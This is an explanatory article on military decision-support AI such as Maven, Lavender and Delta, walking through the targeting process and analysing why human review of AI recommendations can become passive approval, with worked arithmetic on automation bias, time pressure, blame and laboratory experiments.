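# Military and intelligence decision-support AI and the risk of passive human approval in crises

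## What military decision-support systems do and what the human is asked to check

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use software to sort what their sensors collect, pick out possible targets and suggest courses of action. A person usually makes the formal decision, so that someone can reject what the software produces. An officer approves the strike, an analyst signs the assessment, and in a crisis a head of government may take or refuse advice that software helped to write.

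People disagree about how much that power matters in practice. Critics at a Washington hearing in September 2026 warned that AI targeting may outpace the people who have to authenticate it (Oliverio 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) argues instead that human judgment remained central to targeting in the American campaign against Iran that year.

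### Decision support and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system (DSS) is software that gives a human decision-maker information, rankings or recommendations but does not carry out the decision. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) dates such systems to the 1970s and says the early ones relied on elaborate decision trees. Users could often check a result by redoing the calculation. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large volumes of data. Nobody can redo that work by hand, so whoever checks the output has to compare it with other evidence.

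The Red Cross defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. Nadibaidze and colleagues use this definition, but the boundaries of the category are still disputed, as Tan (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The distinction between autonomous weapons and decision support still matters in practice, because the Pentagon's main directive on lethal autonomy covers weapons but not decision support. Rosen and Anderson-Samways criticise this gap in their policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*.

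*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of a modern decision-support system. The system takes in data, generates insights for each user, lets users build their own displays, shares its knowledge base, connects to other military systems and automates the steps that follow a decision. The paper's example of the last function is the Maven Smart System, the American military's main AI-supported targeting and command platform, which the software company Palantir built. Maven is still decision support, but a human's approval of its recommendation is the last step before it sends the target data and the fire order to the artillery unit.

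Military writers describe a human's role in a system as in, on or out of the loop. A missile battery with a human *in* the loop holds its fire until an officer approves. With a human *on* the loop, it fires unless the officer stops it. With the human *out* of the loop, the officer can neither approve the shot nor stop it. An officer who does nothing therefore prevents the shot in the first arrangement and permits it in the second. Writers use these terms loosely. In a list of research findings from the Modern War Institute, at the US military academy at West Point, a call for commanders to remain the final arbiters of lethal force appears under "human-on-the-loop", although a final arbiter would ordinarily be in the loop. Nadibaidze and colleagues stress that neither label guarantees good human involvement.

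### Kinds of software

Public debate tends to run very different programs together under the name of AI. Each leaves the reviewer with a different job.

Image recognition marks objects in photographs and video, typically with a box, a label and a confidence score. The reviewer can look at the same picture. The score is a weak guide to whether the label is right, because classifiers can give a wrong label a high score, as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn, and a model trained to find tanks in European or winter scenes may fail in a desert.

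Data fusion joins records from many sources into one picture. According to Wood and colleagues, Palantir's MetaConstellation draws on satellites, radar, acoustic detectors, ships' identification signals and social media posts. An error may come from one stale record or from a false link between two accurate ones. The map looks tidy either way, so the reviewer has to open the sources to find the error.

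Some systems go further and score people or places as possible targets. Wood and colleagues note that such a system may make exactly the same mistakes as one that only processes intelligence. But more depends on its output, and the human can hand over more of a morally weighty decision to it.

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, summarise reports and propose options in ordinary prose. In March 2026 an unnamed American defence official described how one might be used in targeting. Staff would give the model a list of possible targets and ask it to prioritise them, considering factors such as where aircraft were, and humans would vet the answer. Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026) reports this as something the military *might* do; Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* presents it as current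 practice. The second account rightly separates this conversational layer from the image recognition with which Maven began. Someone checking an image can see that a box around a truck is wrong, but a summary that omits the one report contradicting the rest still reads well, and a checker will notice the omission only by going back to the reports.

Nadibaidze and colleagues sort systems by output instead: some describe, some predict and some prescribe. One product may do all three.

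### The systems in use, and why militaries want them

By March 2026 all the American combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations by region or function, were using Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Israel has used Gospel to propose buildings and Lavender to propose people as targets in Gaza. Ukraine has Delta, a battlefield-management platform. These systems appeal to militaries because they help process large amounts of data, speed up operations and reduce staff. By 2019 American drones in the Middle East had gathered more than 4 million hours of video, far more than analysts could watch. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, with AI tools helping to manage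 the data. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that with Maven a team of 20 did targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. Many of those 2,000 presumably spent their days copying figures between documents, but a smaller team has fewer people who might notice a wrong figure.

Ukraine's systems show how varied the category is. Delta, which the defence ministry built with NATO partners, gives commanders live maps that they use with other intelligence to decide where to attack. Kropyva is an older, simpler tool that a volunteer group wrote in 2014 for artillery calculations. A scout enters coordinates on an Android tablet, and the nearest battery receives them. By one report, 90 to 95% of Ukrainian gunners use it. GIS Arta also passes enemy positions to artillery, though some experts regard such tools as traditional software with no AI. Griselda gathers material from satellites,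 drones, social networks and hacked enemy databases, and the minister Mykhailo Fedorov put the delay between a report's entry and its receipt at 28 seconds. Palantir's chief executive has claimed that his company's software accounts for most of the targeting in Ukraine. These figures come largely from people who make or promote the tools, and Nadibaidze and colleagues, who collected them, could not verify them independently. The 28-second figure measures how fast information travels, but none of the figures measures how carefully the people who receive it read it.

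### One target, step by step

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the American targeting process. The Pentagon approved a new version in April 2026 that opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets, according to Amoussou's *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reading of internal documents. The Air Force then reissued its own targeting doctrine on 1 May, with 50 revised definitions and new requirements on civilian harm, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026). The 2018 edition is still useful for showing where people take part in the process. Suppose the target is a warehouse at the edge of a port, where an enemy may be storing rockets.

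The first step is *collection*, in which satellites photograph the port and aircraft intercept radio traffic. Software can file the images and intercepts by place and time and match related items. People choose where to point the sensors, and they have to know how old each item is and where it came from.

At the *detection* stage, an image-recognition program marks three vehicles outside the warehouse as rocket carriers. An analyst checks the picture to see whether they could be ordinary lorries.

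*Nomination* proposes the warehouse as a potential target and opens an electronic folder on it. Software can fill the folder and rank the warehouse against other candidates. The analyst has to establish what the building does for the enemy and why striking it would serve the commander's objectives, which is harder than recognising a vehicle. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (an edition older than the May revision) acknowledges that function often cannot be observed directly, and that reaching a plausible conclusion may take speculation and much inference.

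In *vetting*, intelligence agencies outside the command check whether the folder describes the building correctly. Software can search for reports that contradict the description. This step is the closest to an independent second opinion, but it is optional under the 2018 doctrine. Commanders request it for targets that carry a high risk of being misdescribed or of having both civilian and military uses, since vetting every target would overwhelm the agencies. The commander does not have to follow the agencies' answer.

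*Legal and collateral-damage review* follows. A validation board checks the warehouse against the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's guidance. Staff also consult the no-strike list, which records protected places such as hospitals and schools. Software can compare coordinates with the list instantly, but the result depends on the list being accurate. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how staffs working from separate spreadsheets may keep an obsolete copy, so that a site moved to the no-strike list stays on a target list. A shared database would prevent that error. Software can also help estimate the harm a given weapon would cause to civilians. This is a task for certified staff, and the U.S. Air Force's *AFI14-417* (2026) treats it as part of target development at unit level. A military lawyer advises, and the commander weighs the expected harm against the military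 advantage. The Joint Chiefs of Staff rule out deciding this "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". Cases above a set threshold go to the defence secretary or the president.

*Approval* is the step that the phrase "a human decides" calls to mind. In deliberate planning, the commander receives a draft list of targets and approves, rejects or changes it. One air planning cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets, and software can order the list and produce the briefing slides. The commander can question individual entries, but for most of them can do little more than confirm that others did their work. Merel Ekelhof, a targeting scholar cited by Nadibaidze and colleagues, puts the intelligence staff's share of targeting at 85 to 90%. So the commander's signature may mean what it always did while the staff checks behind it have become less thorough.

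Before the strike, planners match weapons and aircraft to the warehouse. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to handle the scheduling well, since it resembles parcel delivery, but to be unreliable at choosing the weapon. During the mission, staff and crews confirm the target's identity and location and check whether hitting it still serves a purpose. This is their last chance to call off the attack, for example if children are playing in the yard. Software can help by tracking the target and flagging changes.

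*Assessment* compares the result of a strike with what was intended. Software can show before-and-after images side by side, and analysts judge whether the weapon hit the right building, what it achieved and whom it harmed. If they discover that a warehouse hit as a military target held grain, the finding can only improve decisions about later targets.

### Deliberate and dynamic targets

The warehouse was a deliberate target, one that staff chose and vetted in advance. A dynamic target appears, or becomes urgent, during operations. The air planning cycle for deliberate targets takes 72 hours from guidance to the start of execution, while dynamic targeting usually happens within the current 24-hour period. The U.S. Air Force warns against equating deliberate targets with fixed ones and dynamic targets with mobile ones. Planners can schedule an attack on a vehicle days ahead, and a building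 can become a dynamic target when someone important walks into it.

For dynamic targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff give a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The same general standards of diligence apply, but the staff may know less about the target when they act. In an example from Rosen and Anderson-Samways, a target is about to move, so an analyst asks the DSS for new options that use only the forces already nearby. The available bomb has a larger blast radius. The system updates the damage estimate, and the commander and the lawyer must now weigh a greater danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. They all keep their roles but lose the time to find out whether the new estimate is right. An essay on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional website, describes a commander answering for recommendations they cannot fully audit "on a clock that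 closes in ninety seconds". The figure is the author's illustration, not a measurement.

### Relying too much, too little and well

Automation bias means relying on an automated aid more than its accuracy and the other available evidence justify. It leads to two kinds of mistakes, which the warehouse example can illustrate.

A *commission error* occurs when a person acts on a wrong machine recommendation. For example, a decision-support system labels a building a rocket store. An officer has a recent photograph of men unloading grain there but approves the strike anyway because the label looks authoritative.

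An *omission error* is failing to notice or act because the machine raised no alert. For example, a clinic that opened next door last month may be missing from the database. The officer can see ambulances in the drone video but raises no question because no warning appears.

*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite error, in which a person rejects machine advice that is better than their own judgment. Suppose a program has for months distinguished real launchers from inflatable decoys more accurately than the analysts. After the program makes one embarrassing mistake, an officer starts ignoring its advice and fires a scarce missile at a launcher it had correctly identified as a decoy.

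*Calibrated reliance* means following a system when it is likely to be right and overriding it when it is likely to be wrong. Suppose a decision-support system recommends 100 targets. Eighty rest on recent imagery, and 76 of those are correct. Twenty rest on old imagery, and only 10 of those are correct. An officer who approves everything passes 14 wrong targets. One who rejects everything passes no wrong targets but also rejects 86 correct ones. A calibrated officer approves the 80, sends the other 20 back for new imagery, and passes 4 wrong targets at that stage. An officer who sends back 20 at random has the same 80% approval rate but passes about 11 wrong targets, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether an officer is using judgment or acting out of habit.

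### Could the check have changed the outcome?

A better test of human control is whether the human's check could have changed the outcome. *Passive approval* is formal human consent given without such a check. A reviewer who approves a sound recommendation has still made a real check if they would have had a fair chance of catching an unsound one. For that, they need some evidence besides the recommendation itself and enough time to examine it. Their refusal must also be able to affect what happens, so a reviewer who spots the grain lorries but cannot delay the strike has not made a real check.

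Review time alone is a poor measure of whether a human check is adequate. Half a minute may be enough to see that a box on a screen contains a bus, but far too little to work out whether the man who lives in a certain house is a fighter. Adequacy also depends on the kind of error. A lawyer who reads only the target folder may well catch a disproportionate attack, but has no way of knowing that the folder's photograph of the building is three years old.

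## Why a human check can turn into assent

Reviewers sometimes approve a bad recommendation because they have no evidence that it is bad or no time to check it. Sometimes they check it, have doubts and approve it anyway. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls such cases "fictional human oversight", in which a reviewer is formally in charge but lacks the time, expertise, evidence, authority or incentives to judge independently. These cases need separate remedies, since an extra hour does not help an officer whose documents all come from the same faulty database.

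### Information

Reviewers who catch only a tenth of a decision-support system's errors barely improve its target list. Suppose the system nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them are wrong, and reviewers never reject a correct nomination. If they catch half the errors, they approve 50 wrong targets, which make up 5.3% of the approved list. If they catch a tenth, they approve 90 wrong targets, or 9.1% of the list. If they catch none, they approve all 100, or 10%.

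The share of errors a reviewer catches depends heavily on what the reviewer can see that the system could not. A reviewer who has only the system's own data can catch cases where the system misread it, such as a bus labelled as a missile carrier, but not errors in the data itself, such as an out-of-date photograph.

A second signature may add little for the same reason. Two reviewers who each independently catch half of 100 errors leave 25 uncaught. But if both read the same folder and miss the same errors, the second reviewer catches nothing new and 50 remain.

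*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) gives a simple formal example. A person sees a number H and a machine sees a number M, each drawn at random between 0 and 1. The outcome is bad whenever the two add up to 1 or more. If M is 0.6, someone who knows only M can say only that the chance of a bad outcome is 60%. Someone who also knows H knows the outcome for certain, so the person is useful here only because they know H.

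Real private information is messier than H, and people can use it badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule an algorithm when setting bail, the conditions on which an arrested person leaves jail before trial. When they overruled it, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance, even though judges can learn things about a defendant in court that an algorithm never receives. We can't infer from bail decisions how an intelligence officer with a fresh radio intercept would perform, but they do show that giving reviewers extra evidence, and the power to act on it, may make decisions worse.

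### Time

Twenty reviewers working a 12-hour shift without a break have 14,400 minutes between them. If they share 1,000 target nominations, each nomination gets about 14 minutes. With 5,000 nominations, each gets just under 3 minutes, and with 10,000, less than a minute and a half. The same 20 people could approve 43,200 targets in a shift if they spent 20 seconds on each, the length of some reviews reported from Gaza.

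To see how this affects errors, suppose a proper check takes the full 14.4 minutes and catches half of the wrong nominations, while a glance catches none. The reviewers properly check as many randomly chosen cases as they can and approve the rest after only a glance. A tenth of all nominations are wrong, as before.

| Nominations per shift | Average minutes available for each | Share checked properly | Wrong nominations | Wrong nominations approved |
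|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14.4 | 100% | 100 | 50 |
| 2,000 | 7.2 | 50% | 200 | 150 |
| 5,000 | 2.9 | 20% | 500 | 450 |
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 10% | 1,000 | 950 |

The reviewers catch 50 errors in every row. Their effort doesn't drop and the system doesn't become less accurate, but ten times the volume produces 19 times as many wrong approvals.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), which concerns AI output in general, argues that review becomes nominal in this way when reviewers or their organisation are blamed for errors, the capacity to review grows slowly, and anyone can submit material with little effort. The last condition does not fit a military headquarters well, because strangers cannot submit targets to it and its commander can cap nominations or assign more reviewers. Overload in a targeting cell is therefore something the commander permits. But commanders buy these systems largely to get through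 more targets, and a cap would sacrifice some of that increase.

Reviewers can also give harder cases more time. They might clear a tank in open desert in one minute and spend an hour on an apartment block, which is a far better use of 14,400 minutes than dividing them equally. This works if they have a reliable way to identify the difficult cases. If they sort by the system's own confidence score, they give the least attention to the errors it makes with high confidence.

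Operators need more than time to check a recommendation properly. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants the law to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon engages, says they also need training, a display that shows the basis for the recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question it. The arithmetic also omits any effect of time pressure on how people think. A deadline might make operators defer more readily even to advice they have had time to examine, but this can be determined only by experiment.

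### Blame

Suppose now that a reviewer has both evidence and time, and comes to doubt the recommendation. Let q be the chance, in the reviewer's own estimate, that the machine is wrong. Let A be the cost of accepting bad advice and R the cost of rejecting good advice. Accepting then has an expected cost of q × A, and rejecting has an expected cost of (1 − q) × R. Overriding is the cheaper choice when the first is larger than the second, which rearranges to

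q > R / (A + R).

If rejecting good advice and accepting bad advice are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and the reviewer overrides the machine whenever it is more likely wrong than right. If rejecting good advice is nine times as bad as accepting bad advice, the threshold is 0.9, and a reviewer who thinks there is an 80% chance that the machine is wrong will still approve its recommendation.

The threshold depends on whose losses are counted. McLaughlin and Spiess derive the same threshold in different notation, then add a personal penalty, D, for wrongly rejecting the machine's advice. The threshold becomes (R + D) / (A + R + D). If both mistakes do equal harm to the armed force as a whole (A = R = 1), it would want an override whenever q is above 0.5. But a reviewer who expects an additional personal penalty of 8 for overruling a correct recommendation has a threshold of 0.9. When q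 is between 0.5 and 0.9, the reviewer will let through a recommendation that the force would want stopped.

Such a reviewer may have an accurate view of the machine. More training about its weaknesses would raise q in some cases but would not change the penalty. McLaughlin and Spiess name audits and public backlash as possible sources of the penalty. They suggest it may also be psychological, because people who treat the recommendation as the default may feel a loss more keenly after departing from it.

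A crisis can raise the threshold for both good and bad reasons. If a launcher may be about to fire on a crowded base, people there could die if the reviewer wrongly rejects the target. This raises R for everybody, and a sensible commander would accept weaker evidence than in a quiet week. The personal penalty may rise too. Oxford Political Review's *Governing Acceleration* (2026) observes that when systems present recommendations as high-confidence assessments, disagreement can look reckless and delay can look incompetent. The reviewer can avoid the choice in quieter times by asking for another photograph, but in a crisis that request may have much the same effect as a refusal because the launcher moves in the meantime.

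Fear of blame can also lower the threshold for overriding the system. An officer who expects a court martial for hitting a clinic faces a very large penalty for wrongly approving a strike (A). If A is nine times the penalty for wrongly rejecting one (R), the officer should override whenever the probability that the recommendation is wrong exceeds 0.1. Personal liability therefore does not always produce assent. Its effect depends on which of the two mistakes superiors are more likely to discover and punish. They will probably hear about it if an officer rejects a real launcher that fires the next morning, but a strike on the wrong house may come to light only if somebody investigates.

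Some evidence suggests that people follow recommendations partly because doing so protects them from blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges already had a computed prediction of whether a defendant would miss court or be rearrested. In June 2011 the state left the risk calculation unchanged but added a recommendation that judges not demand money from defendants at low or moderate risk. Lenient decisions for these defendants rose by 50%. Part of the rise occurred because the policy also required judges to consider the predictions, which some had been ignoring. After allowing for that, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself raised lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40%. Because the recommendation contained no new prediction about the defendant, Albright's preferred explanation is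 that it made judges less worried about mistakes. A judge who released someone who then committed a crime could share the blame with whoever designed the recommendation.

Judges may have had other motives. A recommendation also signals what the state regards as normal, and some judges may have wanted to comply. The protection from blame that a recommendation offers also doesn't sway everyone. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia found that risk tools had little effect on incarceration and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the advice. Albright measured whether judges demanded money bail in particular kinds of case, while the brief covered incarceration rates, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to. Still, if blame drove everyone to follow the machine, we would not expect so much variation. Officers may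 vary less than judges because superiors write their evaluations, but that is a guess.

### Reliability

Frequent agreement with a machine may only mean that its recommendations are good, though people who worry about passive approval sometimes treat such agreement as a bad sign in itself.

Suppose 2% of a system's nominations are wrong, and an officer has evidence against one of them, such as a photograph of grain sacks in the doorway of a supposed rocket store. Such evidence turns up for half of all wrong nominations and 5% of correct ones, so it is ten times as likely when the system is wrong as when it is right (a *likelihood ratio* of 10). Out of 1,000 nominations, 20 are wrong, and 10 of those come with such evidence. Of the 980 correct ones, 49 do. Of the 59 nominations with such evidence, 10 are therefore wrong, so q, the probability that the officer's nomination is wrong, is about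 0.17.

If the system instead errs 20% of the time, 200 nominations are wrong, 100 of them with a photograph, and 800 are correct, 40 of them with a photograph. Then q is 100 out of 140, or about 0.71.

The photograph is equally good evidence in both cases. If wrongly approving a nomination is as harmful as wrongly rejecting one, the officer should follow the first system and overrule the second. An officer who overruled the first system every time such a photograph appeared would reject 49 sound nominations to stop 10 bad ones.

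Whether that is a bad trade depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If killing the people in a grain warehouse is nine times as bad as sparing a rocket store, the threshold falls to 0.1 and the officer should stop the strike in both cases. If fear of blame has pushed the officer's threshold up to 0.9, the officer lets both strikes go ahead. An observer who sees only that an officer approved a target despite a worrying photograph can't tell whether the officer was being sensible, careless with other people's lives or protecting a career.

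The same arithmetic shows that a human check may be unable to change the decision, even before anyone opens the folder. With a 2% error rate, contrary evidence needs a likelihood ratio above 49 to justify an override at a threshold of 0.5, and above 441 at a threshold of 0.9. Few photographs provide evidence that strong. If an officer could not plausibly find anything strong enough to justify an override, the officer's consent is passive approval in the strict sense, even if the officer reads attentively.

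For some tasks, people should defer to the machine. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, describes how US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick of an F/A-18 while a catapult launches it from a carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than an elite pilot can and manual corrections make a crash more likely. Kahn argues more broadly that putting a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security and may add to the burden on people under stress.

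A catapult launch, though, is nearly the same event every time, and engineers soon learn when the computer gets one wrong. Targeting situations vary more, and errors are slower to come to light. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the American military used Maven to track refugees in Ukraine after the Russian invasion. The image-recognition component had been trained on Middle Eastern imagery, chiefly from Afghanistan, and was of little use until its developers added satellite pictures of Ukraine. An officer who relied on its record in Afghanistan would have misjudged how often it erred in Ukraine. In targeting, an enemy can also study the system and try to make it fail.

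The error rate is also hard to learn. Commanders may never find out whether a nomination they rejected was correct, and if they approve one, the bomb may destroy the evidence. An officer who trusts a system because it is 98% accurate is relying on somebody's measurement, and should want to know where and when it was made.

A high agreement rate doesn't prove automation bias. If a system is right 98% of the time, a reviewer who judges every recommendation correctly will still agree with it 98% of the time. To detect bias, evaluators have to know which recommendations were wrong and check whether the reviewer accepted them.

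### Distance and responsibility

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006) suggests that a computer interface may change how far people feel that a decision is theirs. The interface may act as what Cummings calls a *moral buffer*, an artefact or process that lets people distance themselves ethically from what they do. This differs from moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for switching off one's own disapproval in order to do something reprehensible. A moral buffer makes it less clear who acted, which can make disengagement easier.

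One source of the buffer is remoteness. Cummings cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, in which an experimenter told volunteers to give what they believed were electric shocks to another person. By Cummings's account, 70% refused when they could see the victim, and 35% refused when the victim was out of sight and contact. The other source is the machine's apparent authority. The designers of APACHE, a hospital system that estimates when further treatment of a patient would be futile, meant it for consultation only. Cummings worries that after a long run of accurate estimates, overworked doctors could start treating its output as the decision and feel that the computer had switched off the life support, rather than they themselves.

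Gunners and bomber crews were remote from their victims long before decision-support systems existed, so remoteness can't be what the software adds. A drone's video may even bring an officer closer to the people below than a paper map did. The second source of the buffer is more distinctive, but the evidence for it is thin. Cummings cites interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. The interviews show how the students assigned blame, but not whether they would have approved anything they would otherwise have refused. Cummings rightly presents the buffer as only a possibility and notes that researchers did not clearly understand how working together through computers affects people's sense of moral responsibility. Cummings also cites a flight-simulator experiment in which people who had to justify their performance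 made fewer errors of omission and commission. If that result carries over, holding people to account may counteract the buffer.

While the buffer concerns how operators feel when they act, *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines what happens to them afterwards. A car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a *moral crumple zone* is a person who takes the blame for an accident they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

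Elish's first case is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The control room had no direct gauge for an important water level, so operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout the accident. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. The *Los Angeles Times* reported on its front page that the accident was caused primarily by human error.

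In the second case, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009. The automation handed control to the pilots, and one of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The angle between the wings and the oncoming air grew so large that the computer treated the readings as invalid and silenced the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the computer accepted the readings again and the warning resumed. All 228 people on board died. American coverage concentrated on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control".

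Elish acknowledges that not every accident produces a moral crumple zone. When the Therac-25, a radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. News of the overdoses came out slowly, and by then investigators had found fault with the manufacturer. One can also object that the pilots of Flight 447 made a serious mistake that training should have prevented. Elish accepts that operators' actions contributed to both accidents, but argues that operators took too much of the blame while the designers and managers who set the conditions largely escaped notice.

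Elish and Albright seem to disagree about how using a machine affects who gets blamed. In Albright's Kentucky cases, the recommendation apparently took some of the blame off the judge, while the operators in Elish's accidents got more than their share. If an officer reviewing targets will be blamed for approving a bad recommendation, A rises and the officer has reason to override more often. If the officer will be blamed whatever happens, A and R rise together, and doubling both leaves the threshold R / (A + R) unchanged. Fear of blame also can't help an officer check a recommendation better when there are only 20 seconds to decide and no evidence beyond the system's own.

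### Lost skill, shared opinion and pressure from above

Two of the three pilots on Flight 447 had done most of their flying in highly automated Airbuses, where pilots spend more time monitoring than steering. Elish connects this with *deskilling*, the loss of an ability that people stop using once a machine takes over the task. Targeting analysts who no longer build target folders from raw reports may similarly forget how to tell a good folder from a bad one. In the earlier example, a fall in the catch rate from 50% to 10% would raise the number of wrong approvals from 50 to 90, even if the software and the time available stayed the same.

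Automation has made flying much safer overall, as Elish notes, and few passengers would give up that safety for pilots with better manual skills. Deskilling does most harm when people need the old skill because the machine has failed, as pilots do in a stalled airliner. The same is true of target review if the reviewer's job is to catch the system's mistakes. Deskilling matters less for tasks such as copying coordinates between spreadsheets, a skill that a military can do without.

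Working in a group can make the problem worse. In *groupthink*, members of a close-knit team keep their doubts to themselves to preserve agreement, and each takes the others' silence as support. A decision-support system gives the team something to agree on early. If five officers accept an assessment after reading the same screen, a sixth may count five independent confirmations when there is only one. Cummings adds that people tend to feel less responsible for a task they share, and that they may shift responsibility onto the computer as if it were another member of the group, though this last point is conjecture. Groups have also made bad decisions without any software, and a system could help a lone dissenter, who might find it easier to cite its conflicting output than to raise a personal objection.

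Pressure to trust the AI can also come from senior leaders. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, has called for the adoption of AI at "wartime speed". The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* describes military organisations as eager to embrace an idealised picture of decision-support AI, in which software needs less human judgment as it improves. An officer who hears from superiors that the new system is the future of the force may reasonably conclude that repeatedly objecting to it will not help their chances of promotion. This raises the personal penalty D in the formula.

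However, commanders who order their staff to use a system can also require them to question its recommendations. Kahn argues that militaries may be unusually well placed to do this, because they control how their people train and test equipment far more closely than a company controls its customers. Whether they use that control to encourage doubt depends on what they reward. A headquarters that counts targets processed per day but never counts errors caught encourages its reviewers to work quickly rather than look for mistakes.

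### Lawful targets and the erosion of restraint

The mechanisms above all concern wrong recommendations. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) raises a different worry, which would remain even if reviewers caught every error. Shereshevsky and fellow law scholar Yuval Shany develop it in "Military AI and the Specter of the Limitless War", published in International Law Studies' *Artificial Intelligence, War, and International Law* (2026).

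International humanitarian law, which governs how armies fight, forbids some attacks but does not require an army to carry out every attack it permits. Armies have usually attacked far fewer targets than the law would allow, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they could not find or process more. Shereshevsky asks the reader to compare a human staff that identifies 100 legitimate targets in a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day. At that rate, the system would produce 18,250 in a year. Each target might pass legal review, but if the army strikes them all, it may cause far more destruction than the old process could have, without formally violating the law.

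Reviewing each target individually offers little protection here. A lawyer who examines target number 9,000 asks whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage of *that* attack. The lawyer may properly approve it, and then approve number 9,001. Greater accuracy would not help either, because the argument already assumes that every target is lawful. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) take a related position, opposing autonomous weapons even if they would follow the rules of war better than humans do.

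American doctrine already requires more than that a target be lawful. As in the warehouse example, an analyst must explain why striking the target would serve the commander's objectives, and the commander can reject a lawful target that serves none. This requirement does restrain strikes, but only weakly if the objective is as broad as destroying the enemy's forces, because almost every lawful target then serves it.

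Another reply is that the same software may reduce harm. An article in JUSTICE, a magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, argues that until data show otherwise, nobody can rule out that AI will help commanders uphold humanitarian law by drawing on more sources in real time. Shereshevsky accepts that AI could help distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. AI could bring that benefit and still erode restraint, so that a smaller share of strikes are mistaken but more people die overall.

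The hardest question for the argument is what armies would have done without the software. Shereshevsky describes the case that these systems erode restraint as theoretical, and leaves open whether removing them would meaningfully reduce the destruction when bitter enemies fight in dense cities. Commanders determined to strike as much as the law allows might have worked their human staffs to the limit. There would have been far less destruction if those staffs could find only 100 targets a year, but perhaps only slightly less if armies could have hired another thousand analysts.

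## Laboratory experiments on automated advice and time pressure

Psychologists and engineers have run experiments on automated advice since the 1990s, mostly with students and other civilians. Because the experimenters write the machine's recommendations, they know which ones are wrong and can count how often people follow them, which is rarely possible in a working headquarters. The experiments show fairly consistently that people often follow bad automated advice even when they have the means to reject it. Results are mixed on whether a deadline makes this worse.

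### Missed events and false prompts in a simulated cockpit

The classic test of omission and commission errors is an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, which Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail. Eighty students flew a simple flight simulator. Each used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while also watching four gauges and a map. Whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point, the student had to press the right button. These events occurred 100 times over eight flights of about eight minutes each. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced the events and indicated which button to press. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

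The aid gave no prompt at six events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). At six other events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these instructions (65%). Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

Over all 100 events, students with the aid responded correctly to an average of 88.7, and students without it to 83.7. The published abstract says that students without the aid did better, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Students with the aid got about 11 more events right when its prompts were correct, and about 6 fewer right on the 12 events where it failed. Whether the higher average justifies using the aid depends on what the events are. For example, finding 11 more rocket launchers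 in time may not justify hitting 6 more houses by mistake.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced 81% of events when the true figure was 94%, but they followed it anyway. Those who agreed more strongly that the aid let them off-load responsibility made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. This fits Cummings's idea of a moral buffer, but the students answered after flying and may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

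In a follow-up experiment, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both members were responsible for monitoring. On average, crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and obeyed 3.25 of six false instructions, and having a partner made no detectable difference to either number. The partners were not monitoring full time because they also had arithmetic problems to solve, but reviewing officers usually have other work too.

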